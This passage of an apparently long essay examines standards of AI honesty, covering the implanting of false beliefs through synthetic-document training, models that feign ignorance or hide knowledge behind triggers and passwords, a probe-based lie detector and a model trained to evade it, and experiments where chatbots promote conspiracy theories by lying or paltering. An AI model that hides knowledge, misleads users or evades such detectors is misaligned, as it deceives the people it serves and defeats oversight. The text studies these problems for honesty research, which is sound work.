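Direct editing did poorly throughout. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The models trained on documents used the claims widely and defended most of them, except the most absurd, and in debates they often tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, mostly kept its implanted beliefs even with about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, which suggests that the trained models were not just pretending.

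The evidence from internal representations is more mixed. Ordinary probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to judge the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five conceivable ones about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a false claim, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be detecting an incidental feature of synthetic documents. For example, these documents contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text.

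Implanting a belief is also cheap. Models typically began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and generating all 40,000 cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. A company that wanted a model to believe praise of its product would therefore not need to falsely cite a famous laboratory.

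*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, so whether researchers conclude that a model holds a false belief depends heavily on which tendencies they measure. Slocum and colleagues' three measures are a reasonable response, but the results for absurd claims show that a model can have some of these tendencies without others.

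Temporary beliefs, which Evans and colleagues worried about, seem harder to produce. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents, each paired with a statement of the fact it assumed, so that the model would learn to accept whatever facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model dropped the belief when repeatedly challenged in conversation. Beliefs were stronger in 25 models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

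Developers already use synthetic documents to train models meant for the public. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude on documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents describing different principles. These documents are meant to improve a model's conduct, but the same process would work with documents praising a heater.

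### The verdicts on the heater assistant

Suppose the company trains its assistant on 40,000 synthetic reviews, manuals and safety reports that praise the cut-out. The engineers' tests show the cut-out fails in one heater out of ten, but none of the documents mention this. The heater went on sale after the assistant's original training data ended, so nothing else the assistant has learned contradicts the documents. Slocum and colleagues found claims of this kind the easiest to implant deeply. A customer asks whether she can leave the heater on overnight, and the assistant says she can because the cut-out will turn it off if it overheats.

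The answer passes the belief-based standard, and it passes the broad version too because the assistant is not trying to mislead anyone. It also passes the consistency standard, because a tester who asks neutrally whether the cut-out works gets the same reply, and a benchmark such as MASK would record that reply as the assistant's belief.

The answer fails the effect standard because a reasonable customer would conclude that the heater was safe, and it fails the truthfulness standard if truth alone counts. The negligence clause is harder to apply, because if a judge considers only what the assistant could consult, the answer seems no more negligent than naming the former mayor. Evans and colleagues excuse a system that had good reason to trust a misleading outside source, but they treat misleading information from the developer as the developer's own failure. The company therefore cannot use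 its own documents as an excuse.

The answer also fails the selection standard, although the selection happened earlier than usual. The company selected the documents behind the answer, rather than the answer itself, because they would help sales. The assistant would vouch for the cut-out whether or not it worked, and the company would have written different documents if a different claim had been more profitable. The answer fails this standard only if the "speaker" who benefits includes the company, since the assistant gains nothing from a sale.

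Belief-based honesty gives the wrong result here because it tests only whether the statement matches the belief, and the company interfered with the belief. This test usually works for people. A salesman forms his beliefs from what he sees and reads, and his employer cannot easily rewrite them. An employer who wants him to say something false usually has to ask him to lie, so a rule against lying protects customers fairly well. The same rule protects them much less when the seller is an AI assistant, because a developer can rewrite its beliefs for roughly the price of a heater. The consistency standard has the same problem because it uses neutral answers as a substitute for beliefs.

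### Whether the fault is the assistant's or the company's

A defender of belief-based honesty could reply that honesty includes a duty to form beliefs carefully. A salesman who refuses to open the test report so that he can keep sincerely praising the heater is not honest in any way that matters to his customers. Dougherty's ideally honest person would have opened the report, because she seeks the truth as well as reporting what she thinks.

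This reply works for the salesman, who avoided evidence he could have had, but the assistant avoided nothing. It can't see the engineers' report, and everything it knows about the heater came from the company. Reflection probably wouldn't help either, since Slocum and colleagues' models firmly held beliefs of this kind. If the assistant can search the web and a recall notice is there, a careful speaker in its position would look for it. Wang and colleagues think a model regularly exposed to outside information might gradually correct an implanted belief, though they had not tested this thoroughly. But a rule about the evidence a speaker could have consulted is close to the negligence clause, and a judge could apply it without deciding what the assistant believes.

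A stricter duty would forbid believing something because the belief is rewarded. A judge applying this duty would correctly fault an assistant that had become deluded through rewards. But the judge would have to examine the rewards and documents that produced the belief, which amounts to applying the selection standard to beliefs instead of statements.

Another reply is that the assistant is honest and the company is the liar. If a company forges a safety report and gives it to a salesman, it has lied to his customers through him, and nobody would call him dishonest. This seems right about who is to blame. Evans and colleagues would also hold developers, or the people who instruct a system, responsible for its negligent falsehoods. Wang and colleagues advise any developer who implants beliefs in a widely used model to tell the model and announce it publicly, but a company hiding a fault would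 presumably do neither.

Even if the company is to blame, the belief-based standard is still not a good test of the assistant's statements. A customer who hears that the assistant passed an honesty test will reasonably take that as a reason to trust what it says about the heater.

The reply also works only if somebody at the company knew the truth. Suppose only the assistant had read the thousands of customer complaints that contained the evidence of the fault, and rewards for sales and for honesty together trained it to discount them. The managers and the assistant all sincerely think the heater is safe. Nobody has said anything they disbelieve, so a judge using the belief-based standard finds no liar, although the assistant had the evidence it needed to warn the customer. A truthfulness standard is most useful in this case.

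### How this differs from an innocent error

The heater assistant and the chatbot that names the former mayor both sincerely say something false, and both learned it from documents that gave them no reason to doubt it. But the documents were wrong for different reasons. The mayor lost an election after the chatbot's data ended, and the chatbot's answer would have been true if he had won. The company would have written the same documents whatever the engineers had found, so the assistant's answer could have been true only by luck.

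Innocent errors also don't consistently favour anyone. Old data will sometimes make a company look better and sometimes worse, while implanted beliefs will reliably favour whoever paid for the documents. Excusing the innocent chatbot does little harm, because its developer still wants newer data. But if a regulator excuses the heater assistant, every company with a faulty product has a reason to train its assistant the same way.

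The heater assistant is also harder to correct. If a customer tells it that her cut-out failed, it may argue with her, because Slocum and colleagues' models often defended their implanted beliefs with supporting details from the invented world.

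## A model that says it does not know when it does

The heater assistant made a false claim about the product, but a chatbot can also mislead a customer by claiming not to know something. Suppose a letting agency gives its chatbot the maintenance records for every flat, and the records for one flat show repeated damp. A prospective tenant asks whether the flat has ever had damp, and the chatbot says it doesn't know. When the agency's staff ask, it quotes the records. This is feigned ignorance, which means claiming not to know, or to be unsure, when one does know.

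If the chatbot has beliefs, its reply fails the belief-based standard, because the chatbot has the answer and denies having it. The reply fails the consistency standard because the staff get a different answer to the same question. It also fails the effect standard, since the tenant will conclude that the agency has no record of damp. But the chatbot has said nothing false about the flat, so a judge who checks only claims about the flat will pass the reply.

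The chatbot could have said that it was not allowed to discuss maintenance history. If that was true, the reply would meet both the belief-based and truthfulness standards, and the tenant would know to ask someone else.

### How existing scores treat a non-answer

Lin and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count as truthful, even when the model in some sense knows the answer. As they point out, a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 of their questions would count as perfectly truthful, so they also score each answer for informativeness, meaning whether it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

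The best model's score for truthfulness fell from 58 to 21 per cent when answers also had to be informative, so almost two-thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. The score of the person who took the same test fell only from 94 to 87 per cent. One family of models, UnifiedQA, was generally more truthful than the others and also the least informative.

The rule that Evans and colleagues propose has the same gap by design. They say it should almost never require a system to reveal particular information, and that silence should always be an option. This is sensible, because a system can have good reasons to withhold things, such as another tenant's medical history. Ideally, though, they want developers to aim for systems that state only truths and also state any truth they are asked for. Feigned ignorance plainly violates their broad version of truthfulness, which includes being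 open about the limits of one's knowledge, but the rule covers only the narrow version.

Ren and colleagues track non-answers in their MASK benchmark but do not count them as lies, whether the model avoided the question under pressure or had no consistent belief. Their honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so a model can raise its score by evading instead of lying.

In the full results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, lied in 13.1 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model listed, which gives it the best honesty score, 86.9 per cent. But it stated its own belief under pressure in only 13.9 per cent of cases, about as often as Grok 2 (14.2 per cent), which lied in 63 per cent. In the remaining 73 per cent, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. This was probably due more to ignorance than to cunning, because even its neutral answers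 were right only 23 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They reported the share of honest answers as well as the share of lies, and they repeated their comparison of large and small models without the cases where a model had no belief. Larger models still lied more, though the relationship was weaker. Leaving out those cases removes real ignorance from the comparison, but it would also remove feigned ignorance if a model kept up the pretence when the researchers asked neutrally.

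The MASK benchmark covers only explicit falsehoods and leaves out lies of omission, in which a speaker withholds something true. A feigned "I don't know" is both, since the letting chatbot withholds a fact about the flat and asserts a falsehood about itself. Because MASK compares only statements about the outside world, the reply would presumably count as evasion.

### Two models with the same answers

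An example shows what these scores miss. Three models take a 100-question test, and none gives a false answer. Model A knows 80 answers, gives them all, and says "I don't know" to the other 20 questions. Model B also knows 80, but it gives only 40 and says "I don't know" to the other 60. Model C knows 40, gives them all, and says "I don't know" to the other 60.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
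| Answers it knows | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Answers it gives | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Times it says "I don't know" | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Times that this is false | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Truthfulness score | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Informativeness score | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Truthfulness × informativeness | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Replies that match what it believes | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Model B made 40 false statements about itself, yet it has a perfect truthfulness score. Its lower informativeness score distinguishes it from Model A, but only by making it look less knowledgeable. Multiplying the two scores doesn't distinguish B from Model C, because both models have the same truthfulness and informativeness scores.

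If the 40 answers Model B chose to give are the same 40 that Model C knows, the two models' replies are identical word for word, so any score based only on the replies must treat them alike. The models differ only in the last row of the table, and filling in that row requires deciding what each model knows.

If the questions tested for dangerous knowledge, an examiner who relied on the result would conclude that Model B knows half as much as it does.

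### Why "I don't know" is a claim about the speaker

Unlike "the flat has had damp", the sentence "I don't know if the flat has had damp" can be true from one chatbot and false from another, because its truth depends on what the speaker knows. A truthfulness standard covers this sentence, since a feigned "I don't know" is a false statement. But to apply the standard, a judge has to work out what the chatbot knows, and on most accounts knowing something involves believing it. The judge therefore has to consider the chatbot's beliefs, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

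The effect standard has the same difficulty. A tenant who hears "I don't know" forms a true belief about the agency if the chatbot has no records and a false one if it has them.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting every claim of ignorance as true. Another solution is to define knowing by behaviour, so that a system knows an answer if it gives that answer when asked in a different way. This is in effect the consistency standard, and it works for the letting chatbot because the staff can get the answer out of it. It fails when a system keeps pretending not to know however it is asked, as with the models that the UK AI Security Institute trained to deny what they know.

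A judge could also borrow from the negligence clause and ask whether similar systems know the answer. If almost all of them do, a claim of ignorance looks suspicious. But the clause works for false answers because it ignores what the individual system was capable of, whereas a claim of ignorance is about that system's capability. A badly trained chatbot that says it doesn't know who the mayor is may be telling the truth even if every other chatbot knows.

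### Refusing, hedging and pretending

Three kinds of reply are easy to confuse, because all of them leave the listener without an answer. The letting chatbot could have given any of them:

- Refusal: "I'm not able to discuss maintenance history." This makes no claim about what the chatbot knows.
- Vague hedging: "Older buildings can have all sorts of problems." This is true and nearly useless. It passes the narrow version of belief-based honesty, but it fails the broad version if the chatbot is trying to make the tenant think there is nothing to report.
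- Feigned uncertainty: "There may have been some damp at one point, but I'm not sure." This is false, because the records leave no doubt.

A vague answer can also be the honest choice. If a model knows only that someone's birthday is in autumn, "some time in autumn" is a better answer than a precise date.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, had to recognise all of these replies because they were studying how Chinese models avoid politically sensitive questions. They gave a language model acting as a judge a description of twelve ways to avoid a question. One of these, "Feigned Ignorance/Amnesia", is defined as pretending not to know well-established facts in order to avoid a topic, and is separate from direct refusal and from extreme vagueness. In one of their illustrations, a model asked to explain evolution says that it is drawing a blank.

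The judge cannot look inside the model or see the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so it has to assume that a model knows whatever is well established. Under its instructions, admitting uncertainty about highly specialised or recent information may be appropriate. This test ignores the model's beliefs, which is sensible for evolution because any large model has read about it thousands of times. But the test would miss a model that feigned ignorance of a specialised subject, such as how to make a particular toxin.

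It is also hard to tell from this work how common feigned ignorance is. The judge labels each response only as a refusal or not, so openly declining to answer and pretending not to know get the same label. The study does suggest that many of the models' non-answers hid knowledge of some kind. On 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics, adjusting the internal numbers of a large Qwen model cut its refusal rate from 92 to 24 per cent, and the adjusted model gave detailed answers to questions it had avoided. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were accurate.

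A judge cannot rely on the tone of a reply either, because a model may well know the answer when it sounds unsure and may be guessing when it sounds sure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40 per cent. Using hedging alone to tell right answers from wrong ones scored only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

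### Grading that makes guessing pay

A grader who wants to discourage false denials could count only correct answers. Model B would then lose 40 points by pretending not to know. But this scoring also rewards models for guessing when they don't know, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues is a main reason chatbots still make things up. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

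Suppose that each of the 100 questions offers four possible answers, and that Model D knows the same 80 answers as Model A but guesses at the other 20, where Model A admits it doesn't know. Model D will guess about five of them right, so it will score about 85 to Model A's 80. Kalai and colleagues compare such models to students who bluff in an exam, and argue that developers who train for these tests produce models that always act as if they were taking one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

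Honest ignorance is common, and better training will not remove it. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues show that, after the first stage of training, a model should get such facts wrong at a rate at least equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of the birthdays wrong. "I don't know" is the right reply when the model has not learned the answer, but a standard that counts only correct answers treats it as a failure.

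Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to say so in the instructions. The grader chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only when p is above t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 90 per cent sure expects to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know. A blind guess among four options loses 2 points on average. Model D's 20 guesses now cost it about 40 points, and its score falls from 85 to 40.

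### Whether the penalty deters pretence

The penalty solves the problem of guessing but does little about models that pretend not to know. Models B and C still score 40 each, and in this example Model D also scores 40. The rule therefore gives the same mark to a model that hides half of what it knows, a model that knows half as much, and a model that bluffs.

Model B still lost 40 points by feigning ignorance. That loss is enough to deter a model that cares only about its score. But the grader who counted only correct answers imposed the same loss, so the penalty for wrong answers adds nothing. It even weakens the deterrent when a model is fairly sure but not certain. A model that is 90 per cent sure loses 0.9 points on average by feigning ignorance when only correct answers count, but only 0.6 when wrong answers are also penalised.

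A model usually feigns ignorance because doing so helps it gain something else. If training gives a letting chatbot 10 points for a signed lease, losing one point for claiming not to know about the damp won't stop it. Penalising every "I don't know" would also penalise honest ignorance and encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. With no penalty for "I don't know", the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. A 1-point penalty lowers that threshold to 50 per cent, and with a 3-point penalty the model should always guess. Penalising only feigned ignorance would work, but the grader would first have to find out which claims of ignorance were false.

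The rule may encourage a mild form of feigned ignorance. Under it, a model that is 70 per cent sure of an answer should say "I don't know" when the threshold is 75 per cent. In the test this misleads nobody, because the instructions state the threshold and the reply means that the model's confidence is below it. A tenant asking a chatbot whether a flat has had damp doesn't know about any threshold. If the chatbot is 70 per cent sure that it has, the honest reply is "probably, but check with the agency".

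### A test for concealed knowledge

Forensic examiners use the concealed information test to look for knowledge that a suspect denies. They present the true detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among plausible alternatives. A suspect who recognises it tends to respond to it more strongly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's internal numbers.

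The test begins with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each option of each question, Dingeto records the internal numbers at the option's last token, subtracts the average for the wrong options from the numbers for the right one, and then averages these differences over all the questions. The result, w, is a direction that points from "wrong option" towards "right option". On a new question, each option j gets a score

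r_j = x_j · w

where x_j stands for the internal numbers at the end of that option. The option with the highest score is the one that the model recognises as correct, whatever it says. Ten known questions were enough to calibrate the test on the main model, Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test picked out the right answer 70 to 87 per cent of the time, but 28 to 40 per cent of the time on questions the models could not answer, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. The test also worked on models trained to hide what they knew. It found the right answer 85 per cent of the time in a version of Gemma that answered correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger, and 93 per cent in a similar model that other researchers had locked with a password.

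Such a test might detect only the model's planned reply. If a question has two options and the model always gives the wrong one, a probe can find the right answer by reversing the reply. A probe of this kind scored 98.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions. Dingeto checked for this by using more than two options, and by calibrating the test while the models answered honestly and then applying it while they did not. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, but that of the test for recognition did not.

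There is also some evidence that the model uses what the test measures. When Dingeto added the direction w to the internal numbers of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. This is relevant to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a state must affect a model's output to count as belief-like, though the effect is modest.

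The test can distinguish Model B from Model C. Suppose it finds the right answer to 85 per cent of the questions a model knows and 30 per cent of those it doesn't, as it did with the version of Gemma that needed a trigger. An examiner with the answer key applies it to the 60 questions each model claimed not to know. For Model B, which secretly knows 40 of them, the test should find about 40 right answers (34 from the known questions and 6 by luck from the rest). For Model C, it should find about 18. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

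It is harder to tell whether a particular denial is false. Dingeto's detector for single questions has no answer key, so it compares the option the model recognises with the option it chose. On the Gemma model with the trigger, this distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, while a detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.65. The internal detector was most useful when a model concealed answers confidently. As Gemma became surer of its wrong replies, the score of an output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's score stayed near 0.95.

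The main limit here is that Dingeto studied models that gave wrong answers, not models that said "I don't know". The detector for single questions needs a chosen option for its comparison, and a model that claims ignorance hasn't chosen one. A variant for open questions measures only how strongly the model recognises its best candidate answer, so it would suit denials of knowledge better. It scored 0.78 on trivia questions with one model, but Dingeto did not test it on denials.

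The test also needs a list of possible answers, and the detector for single questions needs a copy of the model from before its developer trained it to hide anything. A developer has such a copy, but a tenant or a regulator usually doesn't. The test can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it never had. When Dingeto trained Gemma with a method meant to make it forget hazardous material, recognition fell from 85 to 39 per cent, about the level for questions it had never been able to answer.

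Finally, a model can learn to evade the test. Dingeto trained one to answer wrongly without a trigger and to suppress the signal that the test measures. Recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, yet the model still answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly when the trigger was present. Dingeto has withdrawn an earlier claim that one version of the test survived this attack. A strong signal is therefore better evidence that a model knows something than a weak signal is that it doesn't.

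## True statements used to mislead people

A chatbot that feigns ignorance says something false about itself, but a chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a man unsure whether astronauts landed on the Moon asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot believes they did, but its operator has told it to argue that NASA faked the landings. It replies that the original recordings of the Apollo 11 moonwalk are missing and that NASA probably erased them, that the flag seems to ripple in the film although the Moon has no air, and that nobody has walked there since 1972.

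All of this is true. The chatbot leaves out that copies of the broadcast survive, and that the flag hung from a horizontal rod and moved because the astronauts were handling the pole. The man comes away thinking that NASA probably faked the landings.

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) gives an example. A philosopher like Saul would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics," but she could leave an audience with the same false belief by truthfully saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel."

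### How each standard judges the argument

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based honesty, narrow | Passes | The chatbot believes each statement it makes |
| Belief-based honesty, broad | Fails | The chatbot is trying to create a belief that it thinks is false |
| Truthfulness | Passes | Each statement is true, and the evidence supports it |
| Consistency | Passes on explicit statements | The chatbot would confirm each statement if someone asked neutrally |
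| Effect | Fails | The man forms a false belief, as many listeners would |
| Selection | Passes | The test covers only false statements |

The narrow version of belief-based honesty and the truthfulness standard both wrongly pass the chatbot. The disagreement in this case is therefore between broad and narrow standards, rather than between belief-based and belief-free ones. Evans and colleagues face the same choice within truthfulness, since their broad version would fail the chatbot and their enforceable rule would pass it.

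The result under the consistency standard depends on what the tester compares. If someone asks neutrally whether the landings happened, the chatbot says yes, but its argument supports the conclusion that they didn't. A tester who infers a position on the landings from the argument will find a contradiction. A benchmark like MASK should not find one, because it covers only explicit falsehoods.

The effect standard can also make the opposite mistake, as it did with Pablo's lie about the cemetery. A chatbot that invented a witness to persuade the man that the landings were real would meet the standard, because he would end up with a true belief about them.

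### Experiments with conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and had participants rate their confidence again after the conversation. An AI fact-checker with web access classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so participants who became more confident had nearly always moved away from the truth.

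The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training, and Study 2 used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Study 3 also used the ordinary version, but the researchers withdrew that permission and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The fact-checker scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

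| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: ordinary model | Study 3: accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Average accuracy when arguing for the theory | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Share of false claims when arguing for the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Conversations in which the model argued for the theory as told | 97% | 97% | 85.2% |
| Rise in confidence after arguments for the theory | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
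| Fall in confidence after arguments against it | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds compared with Study 2. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In many of these, it started by presenting accurate facts but ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' confidence fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model argued for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its effect in Study 2, or about 7 to 8 points. By these figures, refusals and weaker arguments each account for about half of the drop.

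Mostly accurate arguments therefore still had a real effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering. It could no longer invent evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, omit their context, and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each study, confidence still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

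### What Study 3 cannot show

Study 3 did not test arguments made entirely of true statements. Conversations contained about 12 checkable claims on average, and 5.9 per cent of these were false, or roughly two false claims for every three conversations. Many participants probably heard at least one, which may have helped persuade them. The model may also have stated outright that the theory was true, which a careful palterer would avoid.

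Looking only at the most accurate conversations helps, but a conversation can contain a false claim and still have a high average accuracy. Those 94 conversations in Study 3 were also not a random sample. Theories with more true facts that seem to support them may be easier to argue for both accurately and persuasively.

Costello and colleagues preregistered the other three studies but not Study 3, although they settled its instructions before collecting any data. They also did not preregister the fact-checking, and they chose to analyze the most accurate conversations only after seeing the results, which makes it more likely that they found a pattern that arose by chance.

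Studies 2 and 3 also had separately recruited participants, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. This probably matters little, since across the four studies age did not reliably predict how far people moved. Study 3 is good evidence that restricting falsehoods weakens a chatbot's power to mislead without removing it. It is weaker evidence that true statements caused all the remaining effect. A better test of that would use only conversations in which a checker had confirmed every claim.

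### How newer models behaved

Study 4 had 1,272 participants talk to one of four leading models of the time, with the developers' default safety settings. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Told to argue for the theory | Did so | Share of false claims | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
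| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent, so participants became less confident in the theory. Nobody had told GPT-5.2 to be accurate, so its training must have produced this behaviour.

Accurate claims alone do not explain this result. GPT-4o in Study 3 mostly accepted the task of promoting a false conclusion and used better facts to do it, while GPT-5.2 mostly rejected the task. Training a model only to avoid false claims might produce GPT-4o's behaviour rather than GPT-5.2's.

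Claude Opus 4.6 made about half as many false claims as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro and persuaded people at least as much. A model may therefore be able to persuade without relying heavily on lies, but three models are too few to establish that. Opus was also not paltering, or misleading people with true statements, because 40.7 per cent of its claims were false.

The false beliefs were fairly easy to undo. After the conversations in Study 1, ordinary GPT-4o rebutted the false claims participants had heard, and their confidence fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But a wholly true argument contains no false claims to rebut, so someone correcting the chatbot's argument about the Moon would have to know about the rod in the flag.

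### Paltering that nobody asked for

Costello and colleagues told their models to mislead people, but models can also learn from ordinary training to mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models from Meta as assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant could see some or all of a product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers compared the models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

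Satisfaction rose, but so did paltering, by 57.8 per cent. Each instance was also linked to a larger loss for the customer, 0.89 on the researchers' scale after the training compared with 0.49 before it. Claims made without evidence were linked to a loss of 0.53 after the training, so paltering had become the more harmful of the two. The models' beliefs about the facts still seemed accurate, but the models had become less likely to report them.

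These models were small and are now several years old, and another AI model decided which of their replies counted as paltering. Liang and colleagues found that people agreed poorly with one another when they judged replies for paltering and similar faults, although the AI judge matched the majority view 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, an assistant says a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" and omits its high risks. By their definition, this is paltering only if the assistant meant to mislead, and a judge who sees only the reply has to guess whether it did.

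### Whether misleading is better than lying

Someone could defend the narrow standards by appealing to the common intuition that paltering is less serious than lying. Bill Clinton said of his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship had already ended, this was strictly true, and he avoided lying by choosing the present tense.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that the intuition is misguided and that misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else, including the aim and the result, is the same. By this reasoning, the chatbot that uses true statements to mislead the man about the Moon wrongs him as much as one that invents a confession from an astronaut, if both leave him with the same false belief.

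One argument for preferring misleading to lying is that a liar is fully responsible for the false belief, while a misleader shares responsibility with the listener, who drew the conclusion himself. Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, responds by comparing two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, and the other walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet showing. The reckless victim did more to bring about the crime, but the two muggers are equally guilty. She suggests that people prefer misleading because they confuse judgements about a person's character with judgements about what the person did.

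A review of *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* objects that a mugger can succeed without the reckless victim doing anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief. This is a fair difference, but it excuses the misleader less than it seems to, because listeners normally have to assume that a speaker is giving them the relevant facts. Conversation would be hopeless otherwise. Clea Rees's *Better lie* (2014) argues from this that misleading is usually worse than lying, because the misleader exploits our willingness to work out what he means as well as our trust in what he says.

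The best argument for treating lies more severely than misleading statements is that being caught lying does more damage to the speaker's credibility. Webber (2013) points out in *Liar!* that someone caught lying loses credibility both for what he says and for what he implies, while someone caught misleading loses it only for what he implies, so people can still get the truth out of him with a direct question. In Webber's example, Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times in a television interview, and Howard never answered it. His evasion made clear that he had been trying to give a false impression, but it also suggested that he would not tell a direct lie.

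Saul is more convincing about single acts, and Webber is more convincing about rules for speakers whom people deal with repeatedly, such as AI systems. A chatbot that never states a falsehood is worth having even if it sometimes misleads. But Webber's argument supports punishing lying more heavily than misleading, and he does not think misleading is acceptable. His argument also works only if listeners notice that something is wrong. In Study 1, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them.

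### Judging what listeners conclude

The argument about the Moon fails the effect standard whatever the chatbot believes, and consumer law already applies a similar test to misleading claims by traders. The standard's weakness is that people also draw false conclusions from innocent remarks.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient that his test was negative, and he takes "negative" to mean bad news. If the standard depended on what the actual listener concluded, the chatbot would fail for saying something true in ordinary words. A standard based on what a reasonable listener would conclude avoids this, because a reasonable patient would understand the word or ask what it meant.

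But reasonable listeners can also draw false conclusions. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that the beach is five minutes away, not knowing that the council closed it an hour ago. A reasonable guest would conclude that she could swim there. The chatbot fails the effect standard but passes even the broad version of belief-based honesty, because it wasn't trying to mislead her. A regulator could excuse it for lacking the information, as the negligence clause allows for false statements.

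It is also hard to decide who the reasonable listener is. Every participant in Costello and colleagues' experiments already took the conspiracy theory half seriously. The three facts about the Moon might persuade someone like that but not most people.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, avoid the listener altogether by comparing a reply with the information the model had when it wrote it. One AI model splits that information into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another scores how the reply treats each fact, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of manipulation:

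- omitting the fact or burying it
- distorting it or inventing details
- shifting attention away from it
- obscuring it with vague language

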